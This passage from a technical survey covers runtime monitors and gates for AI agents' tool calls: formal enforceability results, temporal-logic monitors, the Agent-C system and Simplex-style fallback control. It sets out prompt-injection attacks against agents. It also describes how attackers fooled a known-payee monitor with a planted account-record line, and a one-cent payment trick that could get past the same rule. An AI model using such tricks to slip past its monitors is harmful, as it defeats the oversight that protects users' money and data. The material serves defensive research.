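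### Events a gate can only observe

An execution monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because nothing can repair the violation once someone has waited too long. But the monitor can't stop time from passing, so it can't prevent the violation. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

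*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into a general condition. It divides actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can observe but not prevent. For the office assistant, `send_email` is controllable because the gate can block it. The user's withdrawal of access, clock ticks and a bank's message that a payment has failed are only observable.

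Two rules adapted from their examples show the difference:

- *Waiting period.* After a failed payment, the assistant makes no transfer for three minutes.
- *Deadline.* The assistant confirms each payment within three minutes.

Both are safety properties. A gate can enforce the waiting period by noting the failure, counting the ticks and refusing any transfer until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the deadline, because it can't refuse a tick. After a payment and three ticks with no email, the trace still complies, since the email could still come, but a fourth tick breaks the rule. The gate could have refused the payment, but that would also have blocked payments that the assistant was going to confirm in time.

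Basin and colleagues' condition is therefore stricter than ordinary safety. Every violating trace σ must have a finite beginning σᵢ that no continuation can repair, and σᵢ must not end in an event that the monitor can only observe. The monitor must still be able to prevent the violation at some controllable action. Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable if and only if it meets this condition, the empty trace complies, and a program can decide which finite traces still have a compliant continuation. The theorem assumes that a program can also decide which finite traces are possible.

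They mostly describe a monitor that terminates the system, but also mention a version that answers each request with "permit" or "deny" and lets the system try something else after a denial. A gate for tool calls works this way.

Whether a policy is enforceable can depend entirely on whether the monitor can prevent a particular event or only observe it. Basin and colleagues consider a rule that after a failure, the system must undo all its steps in reverse order before it continues. If the monitor can prevent failures, it can enforce this rule by blocking a second failure during the undoing. If it can only observe failures, a second failure breaks the rule and the monitor cannot stop it. The gate on an agent's tool calls cannot prevent a tool from failing, so a rollback policy for an agent should specify what happens if the rollback itself fails.

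### The limit for irreversible tool calls

Ray studies gates that can allow, block or replace an irreversible call before it runs. Each gate's inputs are the calls that have already taken effect, the proposed call with its arguments, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes that the answers are correct, and Ray analyses fallible judges separately.

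Call a finite trace a *good prefix* of a policy if some continuation of it complies. The gate's automaton has a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers for data such as names, and counters, which it can keep separately for each payee. Ray proves that for any nonempty policy P,

a gate can enforce P soundly and transparently ⇔ P is a safety property and an automaton of this kind recognizes P's good prefixes.

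"Nonempty" means that at least one trace complies, so doing nothing at the start can't already be a violation.

We prove the right-to-left direction by building the gate. It runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks only the calls that would turn a good prefix into a bad one, so the executed trace is always a good prefix. The gate is sound because a trace can violate a safety property only by passing through a bad prefix. It is also transparent because every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate blocks none of that trace's calls.

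For the other direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent for some P that isn't a safety property. Then there is an infinite trace

x = x₁x₂x₃…

that violates P, although every finite beginning of x has a compliant continuation. Let an agent propose x₁, x₂ and so on. At step t, assume that the gate has allowed everything so far and now has to decide on x_t. Some compliant trace begins with the same t calls. If the agent were following that trace, transparency would require the gate to allow x_t. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it also allows x_t when the agent is following x. This holds at every step, so the whole of x gets through, which contradicts soundness.

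We still need an automaton that recognizes the good prefixes, and we can build one from the gate. The automaton runs the gate on a finite trace and rejects the trace as soon as the gate blocks or changes a call. It accepts every good prefix, because a good prefix begins some compliant trace and the gate is transparent. If the trace turns bad at some call, the gate must interfere no later than that call because it is sound, and it cannot interfere earlier because it is transparent.

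A randomized gate can still enforce only safety properties if soundness and transparency must hold with probability one. Substitution doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies either, though it can make a refusal less disruptive. If the gate can be any program, the condition for enforcing P is that P is a safety property and a program can decide whether a finite trace is a good prefix.

Unlike Basin and colleagues, Ray doesn't separate events that the gate can refuse from events it can only observe. In Ray's model, a trusted clock attaches a date to each transfer, which is enough to enforce a daily cap. Enforcing a deadline also requires the stricter condition.

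### The payment that nobody confirms

The confirmation rule is Ray's example of a policy that an edit automaton can enforce and a gate can't. Suppose the assistant proposes to pay Acme $600. The outcome depends on what the assistant does afterwards:

| Response to the payment | The email follows | The email never follows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | The run complies and is unchanged | The payment stays unconfirmed, so the gate is unsound |
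| Block it | A compliant run has lost its payment, so the gate is not transparent | There is no payment to confirm |
| Hold it back | The payment and the email go out together | The payment never goes out |

The gate has to choose between the first two rows without information about which column applies. If it allows the payment, it can't retract it later. If it blocks the payment, it changes the compliant run, in which the assistant would have sent the email. Substitution doesn't help, because a different action also changes the compliant run, and an equivalent payment has the same result as allowing the original, as in the first row.

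Only the edit automaton can use the third row. Ray concludes that gates enforce a strictly smaller class of policies than edit automata. For runs that never end, the conclusion relies on a later theorem by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker about a class of properties that includes the confirmation rule. Ray also acknowledges that the two models make different assumptions, since an edit automaton can delay an action and still carry it out, while a gate has to decide at once.

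If the bank lets customers schedule payments, an ordinary gate can reproduce the edit automaton's behaviour. The agent's `transfer` call would only schedule the payment and return a reference number, which the agent can put in the email. A second call would release the money, and the gate would refuse that call until the email had been sent. "No release before the email is sent" is a safety property. Because the supplier would receive the email before the money, the email should announce an upcoming payment rather than report a completed one.

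### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

A badly written rule can appear to protect against something but never block anything. If a developer accidentally writes that the gate should refuse a transfer when the day's total is both above $1,000 and below $100, the rule never fires. A program that finds all such mistakes before the agent starts work would be useful.

Ray proves that no program can do this for every policy if the policy language allows two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. The proof takes any Minsky machine, a simple computer whose only data are two whole numbers, and turns it into a policy. Each call of a certain type carries out the machine's next instruction, and the rule fires if the machine halts. A program that could always tell whether the rule can fire could therefore tell whether any given Minsky machine halts, which is a classical example of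 a problem no program can solve.

The gate can still enforce such a policy by updating the two counters after each call and refusing any call that would break the rule. This is easier than the developer's problem because it depends only on what has happened so far, not on everything that could happen.

The problem becomes decidable if the language is more restricted. In Ray's restricted class, counters never go down. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number but not with another counter. Each payee's counters have to work independently of every other payee's. Two simplifications then reduce the problem to a finite search:

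- Every total above the cap has the same consequences, so the checker can treat them all as one value. For a cap of $1,000 in whole dollars, it needs only the values from 0 to 1,001.
- If some sequence of calls breaks the cap, it breaks it for a particular payee. The checker can discard the calls that involve anyone else, so it only has to search the possibilities for one payee.

Ray shows that the check is in PSPACE, meaning that a computer can do it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy. The time may grow much faster, so the check could still be slow for a long policy.

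The restricted class covers revocation, spending caps, rate limits and rules that require a login before access. It can express a daily cap by starting a new counter for each payee and day instead of resetting one each night. A cap on payments minus refunds falls outside the class because a refund would lower the total. This doesn't make the cap undecidable, since Ray's proof uses two counters that can go down and the cap needs only one. But AgentSpec's Python predicates can simulate any such counters, so no checker can work for every AgentSpec rule.

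Basin and colleagues ask whether a program can first determine if a monitor could enforce a given policy at all. It can if a finite-state automaton describes the policy, and the problem is then PSPACE-complete. The problem is also decidable for policies written as formulas with time limits, but its computational complexity is higher. If the policy needs a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack of unlimited depth, the problem is undecidable in general. The rule about undoing steps in reverse order needs such a stack, because the monitor has to remember every step since the last rollback.

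## Agent-C and monitors generated from temporal logic

The revocation policy needed an automaton with only two states, which is easy to draw by hand. But a company's policy document may contain dozens of rules, and drawing an automaton for each one can lead to mistakes. In *runtime verification*, an engineer instead writes each rule as a formula about the order of events, and a program compiles the formula into a monitor. Agent-C, a system from 2025, uses such formulas to decide which tool calls an agent may make.

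### Checking one run instead of all of them

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, contrast runtime verification with model checking, which examines every run a system could produce. Model checking needs a complete model of the system, and nobody has one for a language model and the inboxes and websites it reads. A monitor doesn't need such a model because it checks only the current run. It proves nothing about other runs, but this matters less for a gate, which can check every run as it happens.

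The usual language for the formulas is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977. A formula combines true-or-false facts about each step, such as "this call is `send_email`", using "and", "or", "not" and four operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step | G(update → X email): an email directly follows every calendar update |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step | G(transfer → F email): an email eventually follows every payment |
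| G p | p is true now and at every later step | G(revoke → G ¬email): no email follows a revocation |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | ¬read U auth: no read happens until the agent authenticates the customer |

Two of these are abbreviations. F p is short for "true U p", and G p for ¬F ¬p.

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor has seen only a finite trace u. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts for a formula φ:

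- *satisfied* if uβ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation β,
- *violated* if uβ satisfies φ for no infinite continuation β,
- *undecided* otherwise.

If a run breaks a safety property, the verdict eventually becomes "violated". The confirmation rule, G(transfer → F email), is a liveness property, so its verdict is never "violated". It is never "satisfied" either, because the assistant can always make another payment and never confirm it.

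### Authenticating before reading a customer record

Suppose a customer-service agent must authenticate a customer before it reads any customer record. The formula is φ = ¬read U auth. Bauer and colleagues use a formula of the same form in a C++ example, where a program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising.

The compiler builds one automaton that accepts the infinite runs satisfying φ and one for ¬φ. In each, it keeps only the states from which an accepted run is possible. The monitor feeds every call to both automata. If the automaton for φ has no state left to move to, φ can no longer come true and the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for ¬φ has none left, φ can no longer fail and the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise, the verdict is "undecided". After the compiler merges equivalent states, the monitor for this rule has three states, one for each verdict.

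The monitor processes a trace of five calls as follows:

| Call | Can φ still come true? | Can φ still fail? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `search_help` | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| 2. `read_file` | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| 3. `authenticate` | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| 4. `read_record` | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| 5. `send_email` | Yes | No | Satisfied |

If the agent swaps calls 3 and 4, the verdict becomes "violated" at the third call, and authenticating afterwards doesn't change it.

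The U operator also requires the agent to authenticate eventually. An agent that runs forever without authenticating or reading a record violates the formula, but no finite trace shows this, so the monitor stays undecided. Dropping the requirement would not change the monitor.

The compiled monitor gives each verdict at the earliest call that justifies it. Its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the worst case seems rare. Bauer and colleagues compiled the LTL formulas from a well-known collection of specification patterns, and almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Rules for agents may be even simpler. *Agentproof* (2026) tested 15 practical safety policies for agents and found that all were safety properties that small automata could monitor.

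### Turning the monitor into a gate

A monitor that reads completed calls can only detect violations. By the time it reports the swapped trace as a violation, the agent has already read the record.

To prevent the violation, the gate runs the monitor on the trace with the proposed call appended. If the verdict is "violated", the gate refuses the call and returns the monitor to its previous state. Otherwise it lets the call run and keeps the new state. In the swapped trace, the gate refuses the third call, `read_record`, and the agent can then authenticate and propose the read again. Ray's proof constructs the same gate for safety properties, but here the automaton is compiled from a formula.

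The gate decides whether to allow a call before the call returns a result, so in Basin and colleagues' terms the gate can observe the result but not prevent it. A call can therefore violate a rule such as "no call returns a credit card number" even if the gate checks every call.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the written instructions that come with an agent's *skills*, which are packages of tools and scripts. In its main example, an agent preparing dashcam video for a self-driving car estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The instructions require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent validates only the final output. The error is a missing call, and every call the agent does make looks normal.

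VIGIL turns the instructions into formal rules and checks each pending call against the trace so far. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations (recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were correct (precision). If a rule requires some later step, VIGIL can check it only when the run ends, which is too late to prevent a violation.

### How Agent-C checks the next call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C around rules that can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and the current contents of a database. One of their rules for an online shop, with the tools renamed, is roughly:

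```
Before(
    read_record(id = r), True,
    a: authenticate(email = e),
    output(a) != "not found"
        && state(owner_of(r)) == output(a)
)
```

The agent may read record r only after its call to `authenticate` has returned the ID of the customer who owns r. The `state` term runs a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies, here one that looks up the owner. Checking the returned ID against the owner's closes two gaps in the LTL rule, which allowed the read even if authentication failed or the agent had authenticated a different customer.

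The language has four more predicates. `After` requires a later call, `Seq` requires two calls in a given order, `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call to a tool. The language has no counterpart to X, so it can't express the rule that emails directly follow a calendar update, though Kamath and colleagues say they could add one.

Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic. Write τ[t] for the event at position t in the trace. A rule Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) becomes

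for every t, if τ[t] is a call to P that meets φ₁, then there is a t′ < t such that τ[t′] is a call to Q that meets φ₂.

Agent-C then adds the recorded events and the proposed call as facts about the first positions of τ. It leaves the later positions open, except that the trace has to end at some point. The Z3 solver checks whether

facts about the trace and the proposed call ∧ policy

can be true together. If they can, at least one continuation complies. If they can't, the call would make a violation certain, which corresponds to the verdict "violated". A call runs only if Z3 finds that the two are compatible, so the gate also refuses it if Z3 reaches its time limit of two minutes.

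The continuation only has to be logically possible, so the one Z3 finds may include a later call that the agent never makes, or one to a tool that is out of service. Shield synthesis is stricter because it treats the future as a game against the environment.

### Steering the model towards a permitted call

Agent-C can intervene while the model is still generating a tool call, whereas most gates wait for the complete call and then return an error. To do this, it needs access to the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), which it has with open-weight models. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type. When the call is complete, Agent-C queries the database and runs the solver. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model generate again,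 with a penalty on repeating the same violation.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities, so for those models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. In both cases, if the model produces no permitted call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C falls back on a harmless `emit_error` call, which puts an explanation into the prompt for the next step.

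Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Both gave 100% compliance, so steering the generation did not improve safety. But with steering, the agent completed 42.1% of the retail tasks instead of 36.5%, and 39.3% of the airline tasks instead of 36.7%. It also used 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens on the airline tasks.

### Results on retail and airline tasks

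Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 adversarial tasks, 17 to each group, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling someone else's order.

They compared Agent-C with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt and with two other guardrails. One was AgentSpec, with the company policy written as AgentSpec rules. The other was DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the policy text. On the ordinary tasks, the larger model Qwen3-32B gave these results:

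| System | Retail: complied | Retail: completed | Airline: complied | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| No guardrail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |

A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so an agent without a guardrail gets no credit for tasks it finishes by breaking a rule. This partly explains why adding Agent-C raises the completion rate. Agent-C also gives the model another chance to reach the goal by permitted means.

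The compliance figures for Agent-C are less informative. As in Hong and colleagues' tests, a perfect score follows from the design if the same rules both block calls and score the runs. The comparison with AgentSpec also depends on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote its rules, since AgentSpec's predicates could in principle check the trace for an earlier authentication. The agent completed slightly more of the airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C.

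Stronger models needed Agent-C less on ordinary tasks but still benefited from it under attack. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93.0% of ordinary retail tasks, and with Agent-C its completion rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. On the adversarial retail tasks, unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden goal in 29.4% of cases and unguarded GPT-5 in 3.9%. With Agent-C, no model did so in any adversarial task.

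The checks add some time. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 without a guardrail. DynaGuard, which runs a second language model, took 494.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the rules. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and an agent running on Qwen3-8B complied and completed tasks at the same rates with the generated rules as with the handwritten ones. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. The test covered only one policy, which was already written in fairly precise English, so the result may not hold for vaguer documents.

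### What Agent-C guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace so far can still comply with the rules, it can still comply after any call that Agent-C allows. They also prove that the whole session complies if Agent-C marks its end as safe. The proof must account for results, which arrive after the check, so Agent-C's language forbids rules about the result of the current call or any later one. This prevents a result from breaking a rule that the call satisfied.

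If the agent tries to finish without making a required follow-up call, Agent-C marks the end as an error. Under the office assistant's confirmation rule, Agent-C would allow the payment to Acme and report an error if the assistant tried to stop without sending the email. The payment would already have gone through, as Ray's theorem leads us to expect.

The proofs assume that the developer's functions report the database correctly and that no other process changes the data. In a busy shop, an order could change between the check and the call. The rules cover only tool calls, so an agent permitted to read a record can still reveal too much of it in its reply.

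A larger gap is that the agent itself records the customer's consent. For rules that require the customer to confirm an action, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which adds the confirmation to the trace. Agent-C can guarantee that no refund precedes `action_confirmed`, but an agent that misunderstands the customer or follows an injected instruction could record a confirmation the customer never gave. Software outside the agent could create the record instead, for example when the customer presses a button.

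### Rules about the same recipient

LTL works with a fixed list of facts. An engineer could define "paid Acme" and "approved Acme" as two facts and write a rule connecting them, but the assistant will encounter account numbers that nobody listed in advance. The rule "pay only a payee you already know" has to connect a value in one call with the same value in an earlier result.

*First-order temporal logic* adds variables for such values. With ◆ for "at some earlier step", the rule becomes

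G ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)).

The monitor must now store every known payee, so its memory use can grow with the trace. Agent-C's language has much the same effect because the record r in its authentication rule is a variable.

*Metric* first-order temporal logic also includes time limits, such as "export a file only if the user consented less than 24 hours ago". Some versions can also count and add. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, points out that ordinary temporal logic cannot calculate a rate over a moving period. An Agent-C `state` function could supply the day's total for the office assistant's spending cap.

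### Monitoring recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how well such rules detect attacks that other researchers had recorded. They converted the recorded tool calls into events and replayed them through monitors, without running an agent. One of the monitors was MonPoly, an existing tool for metric first-order temporal logic.

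Their recordings came mainly from two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents against instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. Its recordings for GPT-4o include 123 harmless runs and 6,680 runs under attack, and the attack succeeded in 1,931 of those. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of calls that look innocent until the last one.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They then replaced two with rules about known payees and known email recipients.

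| Rule | Recordings | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five general rules | AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| All five general rules | STAC | 71.8% | None in the data |
| Approval before committing money | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer only to a known payee | AgentDojo, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Approval before sending data out | AgentDojo, office work | 42.5% | 15.2% |
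| Email only to a known recipient | AgentDojo, office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The AgentDojo figures count only successful attacks. In 52.4% of these, a general rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A gate could still have stopped the call in the latter cases because it would have checked the call before it ran. The recordings can't show what the agent would have done after a call was blocked.

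A gate that interrupts 29.3% of harmless runs would be hard to use in practice, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for choosing runs that a person should review. They attribute the false alarms to the recordings. AgentDojo gives the agent a single user message and then lets it work alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore forbids every transfer, and a simple list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. In τ-bench, where the customer keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data.

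The rule about known payees depends on the trace because the agent may read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in both a legitimate run and an attack. The payee's account number appears among the past transactions in the legitimate run, but only in the text of an email in the attack. On GPT-4o's harmless banking runs, of which there were only 25, the rule lowered the false alarm rate from 44.0% to 24.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, it removed 75 false alarms and added none.

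Converting calls into events also caused errors. The researchers' program treated any tool with "ack" (short for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval. It therefore counted `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval, and no later rule in that run reported a violation. The published figures include the correction. Even with perfect conversion, rules about calls and arguments can't detect harm that lies in the meaning of a message, as it did in about 29% of the STAC cases.

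### Records that an attacker can write into

Checking the payee against the trace helps only if the attacker can't add a payee to the trace. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by planting a line in text that the agent reads. The line was formatted like an entry in an account record and named the attacker as a recipient. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94.0% of the 403 banking attacks that it had previously flagged. For email recipients, the same method worked in 99.0% of 203 attacks. The method works if the program that extracts payees from the trace accepts the planted line, even if the line has no effect on the model.

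Accepting names only from tool results would not be enough, because the planted text can arrive in a tool result. The revised rule instead accepted a payee only if it came in the response to a lookup the agent had made. With this change, the planted line never worked, and the monitor still flagged as many of the original attacks and raised no more false alarms. The two versions of the rule gave identical results until someone attacked the rule itself, so a test without such an attack would not have revealed the weakness.

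The stricter rule still relies on whatever the lookup returns, and Kekatos and colleagues note that it fails if an attacker can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it. An attacker may not need to do either, because the rule also counts anyone who has sent the user money as a known payee. Someone could send the user one cent, wait for the payment to appear in the account history, and then inject a request for a large transfer. The researchers propose requiring an approval for the exact payee and amount, which would stop this attack if the agent couldn't create the approval itself. They couldn't test this because the recordings contain no such approvals.

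## The Simplex architecture and switching to a trusted controller

The monitors described so far determine when a gate should refuse a call, but not what should happen next. For an office assistant, usually nothing more needs to happen, but an aircraft or a chemical plant must still be controlled. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs an untrusted controller with a simple trusted one and switches to the trusted one while that controller can still keep the system safe. Simplex is a leading example of *runtime assurance*, the practice of bounding an untrusted controller with a trusted monitor and fallback during operation.

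### A simple program behind a complex one

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow bubble sort is correct, and also have a much faster program that they can't verify. They let the fast program reorder the items on a list but not add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the bubble sort does the job. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

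Control is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's approach therefore allows a command, even a poor one, if the simple controller could still stabilise the system afterwards.

A Simplex system has an *advanced controller* that performs well but has no proof of safety, a *baseline controller* that engineers have verified, and a *decision module* that chooses between them. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

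Simplex was originally designed to make software upgrades less risky. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that never adopted a tested improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug can bring down the system. Simplex lets the new software take control and switches to trusted software if the new software misbehaves. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, the researchers invited the audience to insert bugs into the running controller, and the trusted software kept the pendulum under control.

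The 1995 design also protects the trusted part from the untrusted part. All communication with the outside goes through a *safety unit*, much as Anderson's reference monitor must check every access. One option is to give the safety unit higher processor priority, so a runaway controller can't use up the time the safety unit needs to act.

### The switching condition

The decision module has to act before the system leaves the baseline controller's recoverable region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose baseline controller only brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover's stopping distance is v²/(2a). Its recoverable region is the set of states where this distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

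Suppose the rover is moving at 4 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and is 5 m from a wall. It needs 4 m to stop, so its state is recoverable. If the decision module acts every half second and the advanced controller keeps the speed constant, the rover will be 3 m from the wall at the next decision and will still need 4 m to stop. Braking then would be too late to prevent a crash, so the decision module has to brake now.

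Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the condition formally. Let x be the current state, u the proposed command, η the time between decisions, U the set of unsafe states and R the recoverable region. The decision module must switch to the baseline controller whenever

Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅  or  Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R.

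Here Reach≤η(x, u) contains every state the system could pass through before the next decision, and Reach=η(x, u) contains every state it could be in at that decision. The first part of the condition checks whether the system could crash between decisions, and the second checks whether it could end up unable to get back, as in the rover example.

If the system starts in R and the decision module switches in at least these cases, the system stays safe. As with any safety filter, each command that runs leaves the system in a state where the fallback still works. Unnecessary switches reduce performance but not safety.

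A simple way to build such a condition is to shrink R by the most the state can change in one time step and switch whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique. Because the margin allows for the worst possible command, the system may switch even when the proposed command is harmless.

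Damare and colleagues take the proposed command into account. They use a *barrier certificate*, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. An inequality on its rate of change guarantees that if h starts positive, the baseline controller can keep the system safe. The decision module predicts the value of h at the next decision with a Taylor polynomial ĥ and subtracts an upper bound λ on the error. It switches if

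ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0,

or if the system is so close to its operating limits that it could cross them before the next decision, since the error bound holds only within those limits. This is much cheaper than simulating every possible future.

They tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a local power network, with a neural network controlling the voltage. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. The result depends on an accurate model of the grid and on how much of R the barrier certificate covers, since the method treats a state as recoverable only if h is positive there. Damare and colleagues found h by numerical optimisation, which avoids the reachability analysis that some other methods need. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the way engineers characterise the recoverable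 region limits the switching logic they can derive. If they can identify only a small part of the region, the system has to switch earlier than necessary.

### Returning control

A system that never returned control to the advanced controller would lose the benefit of having one. But if the decision module returns control too early, it may have to switch back to the baseline controller almost immediately. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Its remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum period during which the baseline controller stabilises the system before the advanced controller may resume.

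Damare and colleagues instead estimate whether the system will stay safe for at least m more time steps. They return control if

h(x) ≥ mη|ḣ(x)|

and the state is far enough from the operating limits. Here ḣ is the rate at which h is changing, so the condition asks whether h would stay non-negative for m steps at its current rate. Damare and colleagues treat this as a heuristic and argue that it doesn't affect safety. But their decision logic, as written, returns control without checking the advanced controller's first command against the switching condition. An implementer should check that command too, since a single bad command could take the system out of the recoverable region.

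A tool-calling agent can cause a similar problem by proposing the same forbidden call again after each refusal. The gate can safely return control immediately because `stop` hasn't changed anything, but the agent may never make progress. Agent-C limits attempts at each step for this reason. A gate could also require new information, such as an answer from the user, before it considers the same call again.

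### Black-Box Simplex and the stored plan

Engineers often have a baseline controller that works well but that they can't verify, such as another neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify it in advance. Its decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked and replaces that sequence only with another that passes the check.

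At each step i, with the system in state xᵢ and a stored plan s, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command z.
2. The baseline controller writes a plan t that starts with z and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks whether t is *permanently safe* from xᵢ. If it is, t replaces s. Otherwise the module keeps s.
4. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the system repeats it at every later step.

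A plan is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits under every disturbance the model allows, while it carries out the plan and while it then repeats the last command forever. The rover's plan "brake, brake, stay stopped" would be permanently safe if the rover stops before the wall and nothing else can hit it.

The method can be applied to the rover with the same brakes as before, starting 9 m from the wall. The advanced controller always proposes to hold the current speed, and the baseline controller always adds "then brake to a stop":

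| Decision | Distance | Speed | Result of the new plan | Command that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 m | 4 m/s | Stops 3 m from the wall | Hold speed |
| 2 | 7 m | 4 m/s | Stops 1 m from the wall | Hold speed |
| 3 | 5 m | 4 m/s | Hits the wall | Brake, from plan 2 |
| 4 | 3.25 m | 3 m/s | Hits the wall | Brake, from plan 2 |

At decision 3, the decision module doesn't need to find an escape plan because it stored one at decision 2, so it doesn't matter if the baseline controller produces a bad plan at that moment, crashes or takes too long.

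The safety proof follows the same reasoning. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start. A correct decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, and the rest of a permanently safe plan after one step is also permanently safe. The system therefore has a safe plan at every step, whatever the two controllers do.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a form of transparency as well. The advanced controller's commands always run if

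- each of them leaves the system in a state from which some permanently safe plan exists,
- the baseline controller finds such a plan whenever there is one, and
- the decision module accepts every permanently safe plan.

If the baseline controller is poor, the system stays safe but interrupts the advanced controller more often. The safety proof relies on the decision module and its model of the system rather than on the baseline controller. It also requires an initial safe plan and a way to establish that a finite plan stays safe forever.

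### Robots and simulated F-16s

In their first study, Mehmood and colleagues placed simulated robots evenly around a circle and sent each to the opposite side, so that their direct paths crossed in the middle. Both controllers planned by numerical optimisation, and the researchers limited the number of iterations so that both would sometimes produce unsafe commands. The decision module accepted a plan only if the robots kept their distance throughout and finished moving in directions that would never make their paths cross.

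With seven robots, the baseline controller produced an unsafe plan at step 11, and the stored plan brought the robots to safety. In a harder test with 12 robots, the decision module rejected the new plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. With uncertainty added to the robots' positions or movements, computing their possible future positions took about 2 milliseconds.

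The second study simulated in detail F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues had extended it from two aircraft to larger groups, but nobody had verified it for that use. The decision module required the aircraft to keep a separation of 1,500 feet and to end up flying almost level and moving apart.

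| Aircraft | Closest distance, original system | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
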